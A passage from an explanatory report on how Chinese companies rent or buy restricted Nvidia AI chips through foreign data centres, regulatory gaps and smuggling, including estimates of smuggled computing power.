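The drives held the company's data, and the chips stayed in the Malaysian data centre, although the secrecy makes the trip look like smuggling and the Tom's Hardware headline uses that word. If the new Malaysian subsidiary had bought the 300 servers instead of renting them, the seller would have needed a licence. Malaysia's government said it was checking whether the company had got around US controls, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

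### INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced a deal in Indonesia for about the same number of chips, and this time the supply chain is known. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 GB200 racks, each holding 72 Blackwell AI chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Indosat paid about $100 million for the roughly 2,300 chips, according to PC Gamer.

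The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Fudzilla reports that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech to rent them. It also reports that representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder is a professor, took part in the talks. The chips were in Jakarta, although PC Gamer wrote that they "made their way to China". The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes INF Tech's access as legal and notes that the company was not on the Entity List.

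Aivres's parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. Nvidia could still supply Aivres because a sale to an American company inside the United States is not an export. In 2025, BIS adopted a rule, since suspended, that extended restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies, but Inspur's one-third stake would have been too small for the rule to apply.

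The sale to Indosat was lawful because Indosat was Indonesian and kept the racks in Indonesia. The sale would have needed a licence if Indosat had been buying the racks for INF Tech to own, or if Aivres had known that INF Tech would train models for military intelligence. The law would have been less clear if the tenant had been on the Entity List. BIS controls shipments in which a listed company is the end user, and it would have a good argument that a tenant is the end user when an operator buys racks for that tenant alone. But the operator could cite the 2009 opinion and reply that the tenant receives only a service.

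Tan doubted that one tenant of this size mattered much. He wrote that 2,300 Blackwells were enough to fine-tune a leading model, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That now looks too dismissive, because DePue later estimated that training a leading Chinese model takes 500 to 3,000 Blackwells. Nobody has reported that INF Tech used its cluster to train such a model.

### Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba

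The largest Chinese companies rent on a larger scale. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Tan. That is $80,000 per chip, about twice what the hardware cost in the United States, but the price also has to cover the building, electricity, staff and the operator's profit. If the contract ran for five years, Tencent would pay about $1.80 per chip per hour.

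Japan is a close US ally, and a Japanese company could buy B200s without a licence. Tencent is on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, which might have led a careful supplier to ask more questions under the May 2025 guidance, but the list does not itself restrict exports. Tencent would have needed a licence if it had bought the 15,000 chips itself and only rented space for them in Japan. If the Japanese provider had had a Chinese parent company, the headquarters test would also have applied to the provider's purchase of the chips.

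ByteDance has used B200s through a Malaysian cloud company, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*. Tan writes that ByteDance and Alibaba both seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Someone else had to own the hardware, because a supplier would have needed a licence to sell it to either company.

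The public evidence for all these deals comes mostly from journalists who saw documents or spoke to people involved. Such reporting is weaker evidence than a guilty plea, but there is less reason to doubt it than similar reporting on smuggling, because lawful deals involve contracts, financing and construction work that many people can see.

### Renting from an American company

A Chinese company can also rent chips inside the United States. The chips never leave the country, so their sale to the American cloud company is not an export, and BIS does not treat the rental as one either. Tan points out that even a foreign company's American subsidiary can buy chips for use in the United States without falling under these controls. ByteDance could in principle own a cluster in Texas that it would need a licence to buy for Malaysia.

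Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US intelligence agencies can require American cloud companies to hand over information about foreign customers abroad. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer data centres in other countries. An American provider is also a US person, so the law bars it from knowingly supporting weapons or military-intelligence work, even if its computers are in the United States.

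*U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that American data centres supply about 13% of China's remote access to US chips. ByteDance accounts for most of that share. Some of its American capacity may serve TikTok's US business, in which it still owns 19.9%, and contribute nothing to AI development in China. The November rule did not ban Chinese companies from renting chips in American data centres.

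Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He called remote access "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. He was right that officials had known about it for years, though Nvidia earned money from chips that foreign data centres bought for Chinese tenants.

### Independent operators and hidden customers

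Renting from an independent operator abroad, such as Indosat, leaves a Chinese tenant less exposed to the US government. American agencies have less legal power over the operator's records, and the limits on services by US persons do not apply to foreign staff working outside the United States. But the operator still depends on American chips. BIS can block its next order or put it on the Entity List, and the operator needs Nvidia's goodwill for repairs and upgrades.

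Some tenants rent from the operator through another company. Alibaba used chips in Malaysia that belonged to Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the smuggling investigation. Megaspeed is also suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). According to documents that Bloomberg reviewed, Alibaba signed with Megaspeed through a Singapore shell company, which belonged to a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owned (The Next Web, *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*).

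A company may hide a legal rental because it fears that Nvidia will stop supplying the operator, or that Washington will later change the rules and look for existing contracts. Chinese companies also have reason not to advertise their dependence on American chips when Beijing is telling them to buy domestic ones. These are guesses, since Alibaba and Megaspeed gave Bloomberg no explanation.

Hiding the customer did not by itself make a rental illegal. The shell company could sign a contract without naming Alibaba, and the operator had no general duty to find out who was behind it. But if Nvidia had asked who would use the chips, and the operator had invented a customer, the operator could have committed an offence once that lie reached an export filing, even though the truthful answer would have been lawful.

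Hidden customers also make the May 2025 guidance hard to enforce. A chip supplier that sees only a Singapore shell company cannot judge whether the tenant works for military intelligence. Some tenants may do such work. According to Tan, at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. But state-linked institutions include universities with no military work, so eleven is not a count of illegal rentals.

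### The August 2026 review

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that the enforcement arm of BIS had begun reviewing how Chinese AI companies used Nvidia chips abroad. According to The Next Web's summary, officials were compiling one list of countries with black markets that moved restricted chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely.

The second list was unusual because enforcement officers normally look for violations. They may have wanted it because smugglers and rental companies buy the same servers in the same places, and officials cannot work out how many chips are missing until they know how many are rented. The list would also have helped anyone drafting a rule on rentals. It is unclear from Bloomberg's account which purpose mattered more.

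The Chinese model Kimi K3 prompted the review. Moonshot AI released it in July, and it scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. A senior White House official then publicly accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the statement with the Commerce Department. The BIS enforcement team began its review a few days later.

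The accusation combined an alleged crime with a practice that was normally legal. If Moonshot had rented its chips from a Thai operator that owned them, it would probably have broken no US rule, and the official offered no public evidence that Moonshot had imported any. The Next Web overstated the opposite case when it cited Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese companies were reaching Blackwells by "completely legal means", because nobody can tell from a model's benchmark scores who owned the chips or where they were.

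It was unclear whether BIS had authority over cloud services, because it had built its controls around the movement of physical goods. The House of Representatives had passed a new version of the Remote Access Security Act to make that authority clear, but the Senate had not. The Commerce Department had also shelved draft rules of its own, including one that would have restricted sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of diversion.

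On 12 November Reuters reported that some Chinese companies, expecting the change, had contacted data-centre operators abroad to reserve capacity, and that one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to do the same. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people. They said the companies feared that the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed would help the bill through Congress.

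The new restriction came from the executive branch instead. In November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing a rule on rentals. BIS released the rule on 15 November, and from 19 November large rentals to Chinese companies from data centres abroad needed a licence. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule, so it is unclear how much the enforcement team's two lists contributed.

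## Which gaps have let chips or their parts be bought lawfully?

Chinese companies have also bought chips outright without breaking US rules. Some bought models that Nvidia designed to fall below a threshold, and others bought before a rule took effect or through a company the rule did not cover. US officials have disagreed about whether some of these purchases were lawful.

### The A800, H800 and H20

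The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both the TPP limit and the link-speed limit, so Nvidia only had to get below one of them. It slowed the links of the A100 and H100 and sold the results in China as the A800, from November 2022, and the H800, from March 2023. After the 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, Nvidia made the H20, which has fast links and plenty of memory but does far less arithmetic than the earlier chips.

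| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | 80 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | 80 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 80 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 80 | 3,350 |
| H20 | Just under 2,400 | 900 | 96 | 4,000 |

Slow links matter most in training, when thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results and may have to wait for each other. Engineers can reduce the waiting by dividing up the model so that less data crosses the links. DeepSeek did this with its V3 model, which it trained on 2,048 H800s in under two months in 2024. It reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores (about 15%) for communication, a small loss for a chip otherwise close to an H100.

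In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended sales of the A800 and H800 that autumn. Much of the $4 billion order probably never arrived in its original form, because the rule applied to shipments regardless of when the customer had ordered them.

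The H20 fell just within the new limits. For chips below the main TPP threshold of 4,800, the 2023 rule set limits that combined TPP with performance density. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more needed a licence if its density was at least 1.6, while a chip just under 2,400 could have a density of up to 3.2 without needing a licence. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it would have needed a licence if it had been 2% faster.

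By TPP, a developer needs between six and seven H20s to match one H100 in training. The H20 can be faster at running a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and the H20 reads memory faster. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 needs at least 17.5 milliseconds to read them and the H100 about 21, so with a single user the H20 can produce up to 57 tokens per second and the H100 up to 48. With many users at once, the chip can read the weights once for all of them, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit and the H100 is much faster.

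*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines a case in which H20s were good enough for training too. In November 2024, Tencent released its large language model Hunyuan-Large with the training code, and wrote that it had used H20s. The researchers checked how much they could have learned about the chips from the code alone. The code used a communication library that runs only on Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia has supported since the A100's generation, and a direct memory link that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. This narrowed the options to a few chips, including the A100, the H100 and the H20, but the researchers could not tell from the code which of them Tencent had used.

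The evidence for the H20 is therefore Tencent's own statement. Tencent had an obvious reason to name a legal chip, but its statement is easier to believe because it had openly named the A100 in a paper on an image model six months earlier.

Tencent used its H20s efficiently through methods that were already common elsewhere. Hunyuan-Large uses only some of its weights for each token, the training used short number formats, and standard software split the model across many chips. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. But the same software speeds up an H100 too, and they understated the H20's handicap by putting its performance at three-quarters of the H100's, when by TPP it is about 15%.

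Tencent did not report how many H20s it used, but the added chip cost can be roughly estimated. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion weights for each token, and Tencent trained it on 7 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per weight per token, training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, either 5,000 H20s or 750 H100s would need about 12 weeks. At $12,000 per H20 and $30,000 per H100, the H20s would cost $60 million and the H100s $22.5 million. The controls made the model much more expensive to train but did not stop Tencent from training it.

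Nvidia sold far more H20s than the number of A800s ordered in 2023. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Nvidia to deliver more than 1 million H20s that year, worth about $12 billion. Those chips would amount to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's accounts show another $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter ending in April 2025.

BIS closed the gap that month by telling Nvidia in a letter that H20 exports now needed a licence. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which the 2023 formula had counted. The Trump administration allowed H20 sales under licence from July 2025, but Nvidia reported only about $50 million of them for August to October.

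### Buying before a rule takes effect

BIS often announces a rule some time before exporters have to comply with it. Companies need time to reclassify products and check their orders, and some goods are already at sea. Buyers can use that time to take delivery of whatever the rule will restrict.

| Measure | Announced | Compliance required | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chip rule | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 | 14 |
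| Revised chip rule | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 31 |
| Memory controls | 2 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 29 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | 15 May 2025 (BIS did not enforce it) | 122 |
| H20 letter to Nvidia | 9 April 2025 | 9 April 2025 | 0 |

The first two windows were shorter for Nvidia than they look. BIS had already restricted the A100 and H100 by letter in August 2022, and in October 2023, six days into the second window, it told the company to stop shipping its data-centre chips. A letter takes effect at once but binds only the company that receives it.

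The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) left about four weeks in which it could still be sold to China lawfully. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China could design its own processors but still depended on foreign companies for the best HBM, so restricting it would also slow Chinese AI chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) put the controls into effect on 2 December but gave exporters until 31 December to comply.

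Chinese companies had started buying long before then. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected a restriction. It also reported that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had collected 13 million stacks before the controls began, which would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. The estimate does not show how many stacks arrived in December.

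Some of this memory may have been illegal to sell even then. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and in 2020 BIS extended the restrictions on it to many goods made abroad with American technology. A South Korean supplier that knew its HBM was going to Huawei would probably have needed a licence in November 2024, although one selling to Baidu would not.

Gupta and colleagues noted that Chinese companies stockpile whenever they expect a new restriction, so a leak or a public debate in Washington can prompt buying months before BIS publishes a rule. Stockpiles can also keep a company supplied after a restriction takes effect. In November 2023, weeks after losing access to the H800, Tencent told investors it had enough chips for at least two more generations of its Hunyuan models.

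Stockpiled processors lose value as faster models appear elsewhere, but stockpiled memory can still go into new Chinese processors. The 29-day delay in December 2024 may therefore have harmed US interests more than its length suggests.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

Until November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy H100s without a licence, as long as it kept them outside China. The headquarters test closed that gap by requiring a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. BIS later caused confusion by moving the test.

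In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule put the test for Chinese buyers of the most powerful chips into a section that required a licence for customers almost everywhere, so a separate test seemed unnecessary there. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, it did not say whether it would still enforce the older test.

An anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", began to circulate in Washington on 29 May 2026. It argued that subsidiaries of Chinese companies in most countries could now buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. BIS rejected this in a notice on 31 May. The licence requirement for these subsidiaries dated from 2023, before the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had not affected it.

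In *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, Hawkins reported that administration officials disagreed about what their policy had been. A BIS official told her that the gap had never existed and that anyone who had shipped to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence had broken the law. Other officials believed such sales had been legal until the notice. Some companies had apparently taken the stricter view, because they had kept applying for licences to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia.

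Nvidia and AMD could not have used the gap themselves, because BIS had individually restricted their sales to Chinese customers. The doubt concerned companies that build their chips into servers, the form in which most customers buy them. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) removed one remaining uncertainty by confirming that the notice covered complete servers as well as chips.

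Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips sold this way. One unnamed industry source with deep knowledge of the supply chain told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that the number was in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, the former US official, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale". But Hawkins reported a few days later that it was unclear whether any such sales had happened. An Nvidia spokesperson told her that the company's partners had always acted as if the gap did not exist.

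Sales of hundreds of thousands of Blackwells should have left traces in customs records, company accounts and electricity contracts. At about $40,000 each, 200,000 would cost $8 billion, more than the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that C4ADS found Megaspeed had imported over four years. Their servers alone would need roughly 360 megawatts of power.

Chinese companies also had less reason to use a doubtful exemption while they could legally rent the same chips. The source may have been counting chips that independent operators had bought to rent to Chinese customers, which would look much the same to someone in the supply chain. The evidence for sales of hundreds of thousands of chips is weak, though smaller sales are more plausible.

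FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants stronger controls, thought the notice implied that American companies had sold the chips illegally. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls. Trade lawyers interviewed for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) said the notice was more a clarification than a new restriction.

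BIS has the better argument about the text, because the licence requirement stayed in the published regulations throughout, and a promise not to enforce a regulation does not repeal it. But BIS did not say what its promise covered. A server maker that relied on the promise could reasonably claim it had no fair warning, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that it broke the law wilfully.

The anonymous memo claimed that in spring 2026 BIS had told a company in writing that it needed no licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese customers in most countries. The BIS official Hawkins questioned denied that the agency had issued any such advisory opinion but, when asked about other written messages, said BIS was reviewing its records. Nobody has produced such a document, but if one exists, the company that received it has a strong defence.

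### Chinese-owned companies inside the United States

BIS's notice applies to "all destinations outside the United States", so it does not cover the domestic purchases by Chinese-owned subsidiaries that Tan described. Changing the headquarters test would not close this gap, because BIS can control goods only once they leave the country or move between foreign users.

A subsidiary that buys B200s this way still needs a licence to send them to its parent in China. A seller who knows that the subsidiary plans to ship them without a licence would break General Prohibition Ten.

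A domestic purchase can also lead to a lawful sale abroad, as when Aivres supplied Indosat in Indonesia. There is no public figure for how many chips Chinese-owned companies have bought in the United States.

### Unlisted affiliates and the 50% rule

The Entity List names companies one by one. Before September 2025, a listed company's subsidiary could generally buy whatever an ordinary Chinese company could if it was a separate legal entity and not listed itself. BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries, including its main server business, until March 2025. For about a year before that, suppliers could sell those subsidiaries H20s, which the parent could not buy without a licence.

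Buying a chip through an unlisted subsidiary was illegal only if the chip needed a licence anyway, or if the subsidiary was buying for its listed parent and hid this from the seller. Gupta and colleagues were therefore too broad when they included purchases through unlisted subsidiaries in a paragraph on illegal exports.

Huawei used unlisted affiliates on a larger scale to buy chip-making equipment. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that factories linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024. One unlisted start-up, Pengjin High-Tech, was building its plant across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. At SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, an overhead track carried wafers between a listed building and an unlisted one. An exporter could lawfully deliver many machines to the unlisted building but had little way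 to check which wafers they processed.

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed companies together own at least 50%. The rule covered, for example, a company owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* explains that these affiliates faced the same licence requirements as their listed owners. If the owners were under different restrictions, the strictest applied.

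The 50% rule lasted six weeks. China responded with sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, although Tan notes that US tariffs also contributed. The two governments then agreed a truce. China promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The United States suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 through BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

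The 50% rule was due to return a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it until 10 January 2027. On the day the extension took effect, China said it would extend its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching periods suggest that both governments are keeping these measures for their next round of talks. As of December 2026, the rule is still suspended, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

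The 50% rule matters less for the best AI chips than for equipment, because any Chinese company already needs a licence for those chips. It would still cover some buyers that the headquarters test might miss, such as a Singapore company in which two Chinese firms on the Entity List each own 30% and neither is clearly the parent. It could also affect licensed H200 sales. BIS's January 2026 policy excludes companies on the Entity List, but their unlisted subsidiaries do not seem to be excluded automatically while the 50% rule is suspended.

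### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

Chinese companies can also order parts from foreign factories for chips they design themselves. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei after the 2020 restrictions. In October 2024, analysts opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip and found a die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) made by TSMC.

The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says Huawei obtained millions of Ascend dies through it in 2023 and 2024.

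A foundry (a contract chipmaker such as TSMC) gets a file that describes the circuits, and it used to rely largely on the customer to say what the chip was for and which export code applied. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* described how an intermediary could exploit this. A Chinese designer not on the Entity List could give the foundry the wrong code, but a designer based outside China often didn't need to, because most such companies could order advanced chips without a licence.

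The rules therefore left a legal gap for a non-Chinese designer, at least until it passed the dies on to Huawei. Sophgo's order is harder to defend. If the dies were for Huawei, TSMC needed a licence to make them for Sophgo, even if nobody at TSMC knew who the real customer was. That ignorance, though, could reduce any civil penalty.

The first estimates of the scale were too low. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote of "thousands" of advanced wafers, which they thought was a small quantity compared with what SMIC was making for Huawei. A wafer holds at most about 85 dies of this size, so even 2 million dies would need more than 23,000 wafers. Each 910C contains two dies, so 2 million would be enough for 1 million chips if Huawei had enough HBM to go with them. Huawei's stockpile of this memory made the dies more useful.

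In May 2025 BIS said it would presume that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had been made in breach of US controls, though this does not establish what TSMC knew. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* explained that, because of the presumption, anyone who uses, transfers or services one of these chips without permission risks breaking General Prohibition Ten.

Since the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025, a foundry has had to presume that any advanced processor a customer orders is a restricted AI chip. The presumption does not apply if a designer vetted by BIS certifies that the chip is below the limits, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so a designer could hardly pass off a similar chip as a phone processor.

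This system depended on the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing four months later. If an unvetted designer in Singapore orders a large processor from TSMC, the foundry rule requires TSMC to treat it as a restricted AI chip. But TSMC can still deliver the processor if restricted AI chips need no licence for Singapore. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that the Trump administration had arguably nullified the foundry rule in this way. The BIS official denied this.

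John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, later asked BIS to state clearly that the foundry rule still applied. He noted that many companies in the industry already seemed to think it did. No public evidence shows that a foundry used this second gap. In November 2026 BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster.

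### Oversights, deliberate allowances and unenforced breaches

| Way of buying | Position in December 2026 | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Closed in autumn 2023 | Oversight |
| H20 | Licence needed since April 2025 | Deliberate allowance, except for its memory |
| Stockpiling | Possible whenever BIS delays a rule | Deliberate allowance |
| Subsidiaries abroad, before November 2023 | Closed by the headquarters test | Oversight |
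| Subsidiaries abroad, May 2025 to May 2026 | BIS says this was never legal | Unenforced breach, if sales took place |
| Chinese-owned companies in the United States | Open | Deliberate allowance |
| Unlisted affiliates | Open until at least 10 January 2027 | Deliberate allowance since November 2025 |
| TSMC's dies for Huawei | Foundry rule in place since January 2025 | Probably an unenforced breach |

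The H20 is the hardest to classify. US officials meant to let Nvidia keep selling weaker chips, and the H20 was much weaker by the measure they had chosen. But they don't seem to have intended to allow a chip that could outperform the H100 at some of the work of running models. BIS's April 2025 letter supports this reading, because it added memory bandwidth to the test.

The gap that allows stockpiling is only partly deliberate. BIS chooses each delay knowing that buyers will use it, but it can't know how much they will manage to buy. The gap for unlisted affiliates was known for years, and it became clearly deliberate once BIS wrote a rule to close it and then suspended that rule in a trade deal.

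If a court decided that BIS had suspended the headquarters test unintentionally, the sales to subsidiaries between May 2025 and May 2026 would count as an oversight, and the sellers would have broken no rule. BIS says they did break a rule, and it could still investigate them. It has told genuine data-centre operators that they may keep using the chips for now, so an investigation would not necessarily take computing power away from the Chinese companies that bought it.

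## How much computing power has come by each route?

Nobody publishes a count of the restricted chips in China, and cloud companies don't disclose how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. Analysts' central estimates are about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 and about 1 million rented, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Figures for lawful purchases are more reliable because they come largely from company accounts.

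### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Epoch AI is 90% confident that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time and about a third of China's.

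The one-third figure covers only chips inside China. Epoch AI's figures imply that lawful imports and domestic production came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so 660,000 smuggled ones bring the total to nearly 1.9 million. If Chinese companies also rented 1 million abroad, smuggling supplied closer to a quarter of the computing power available to them.

Epoch AI counted both the chips that go missing abroad and the chips on sale in China. The two totals should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and someone in China has to receive it.

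For the missing chips, it listed a dozen cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out shipments known to have failed. They range from a student who carried six chips to the Supermicro case, and together they come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of the total:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
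| Ten others | 27,000 | 30,000 |

Prosecutors have not said how many chips were in the Supermicro servers. Epoch AI estimated the number from the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent, assuming that half the chips were B200s. It counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, slightly more than the 2.3 based on TPP.

The Megaspeed figure comes from subtracting the chips Nvidia found at the company's sites from those the company had imported. According to the press reports that Epoch AI used, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equal to only about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in unopened boxes, in transit or in a building that Nvidia did not visit. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has since announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips.

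A stricter count would put the documented total much lower, at about 59,000 H100-equivalents. It would include nothing for Megaspeed and, for Supermicro, only the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China in spring 2025, which would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents at the same mix of chips. This is probably too strict, since prosecutors also say in the indictment that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered went to China.

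### From documented cases to a total

The actual total could be higher or lower than 282,000, because some allegations may be false and some smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI corrects for both.

It first reduces the alleged amounts. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then cuts the result by about 20% in case the reports exaggerate. At the middle of each range, this lowers the 282,000 to about 150,000.

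The correction for undetected smuggling is much larger. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggled computing power, so the 150,000 becomes about 600,000. The full calculation, which uses the whole range for each assumption, gives a median of 530,000.

So a documented total of nearly 300,000 doesn't mean investigators have found almost half of the 660,000. It is also close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range partly by chance. A true total of 290,000 could mean that every allegation is right and no other chips were smuggled, or that half the alleged chips never arrived and about as many others were smuggled unnoticed.

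Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its 25% estimate partly on research into tax evasion, where detection is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%. It argues that investigators should catch a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments in a company's books.

The comparison with tax is weak because tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to estimate what they normally miss, but nobody audits a random sample of chip shipments. Epoch AI allows for a wide range, which it gives as 10–80% in its text and 10–60% in a note on the same page. If the true rate is 10%, the 150,000 implies a total of 1.5 million. If it is 80%, the total is under 200,000.

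### Counting chips on sale in China

The estimate from the Chinese market multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Most of the evidence comes from newspaper investigations. In August 2024, for example, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and its reporter spoke to 11. One dealer said companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

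Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers handled 204 to 12,000 chips each in 2024. The middle values are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, which gives a total of 120,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass dealers because the final buyer arranges the import, which raises the total to about 145,000. A few very large dealers would raise it further. For April to July 2025, when H20 sales were halted, Epoch AI allows for bigger dealers because the Financial Times found one that had reportedly moved almost $400 million of chips.

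Advertisements are weak evidence that a dealer has chips in stock. Dealers also sell to each other. If a wholesaler sells 500 chips to a shop and the shop sells them to a start-up, reporters who interview both sellers may count 1,000. Reporters may also miss some sales, because a dealer who privately supplies one large customer has no reason to advertise or talk to a journalist.

Epoch AI combined these guesses using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is, if the assumed ranges are reasonable.

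| Line of evidence | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips diverted abroad | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chips resold in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion because court documents contain firmer numbers. The combined median of 615,000 is higher than the weighted average of the two medians because both estimates have a long upper tail, and a very large draw from either one pulls up the average.

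Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, because an extreme draw from one is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. This is reasonable only if their errors are independent. But both estimates rely on many of the same newspaper stories, and five of the dozen diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of resale evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

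### What analysts knew in 2025

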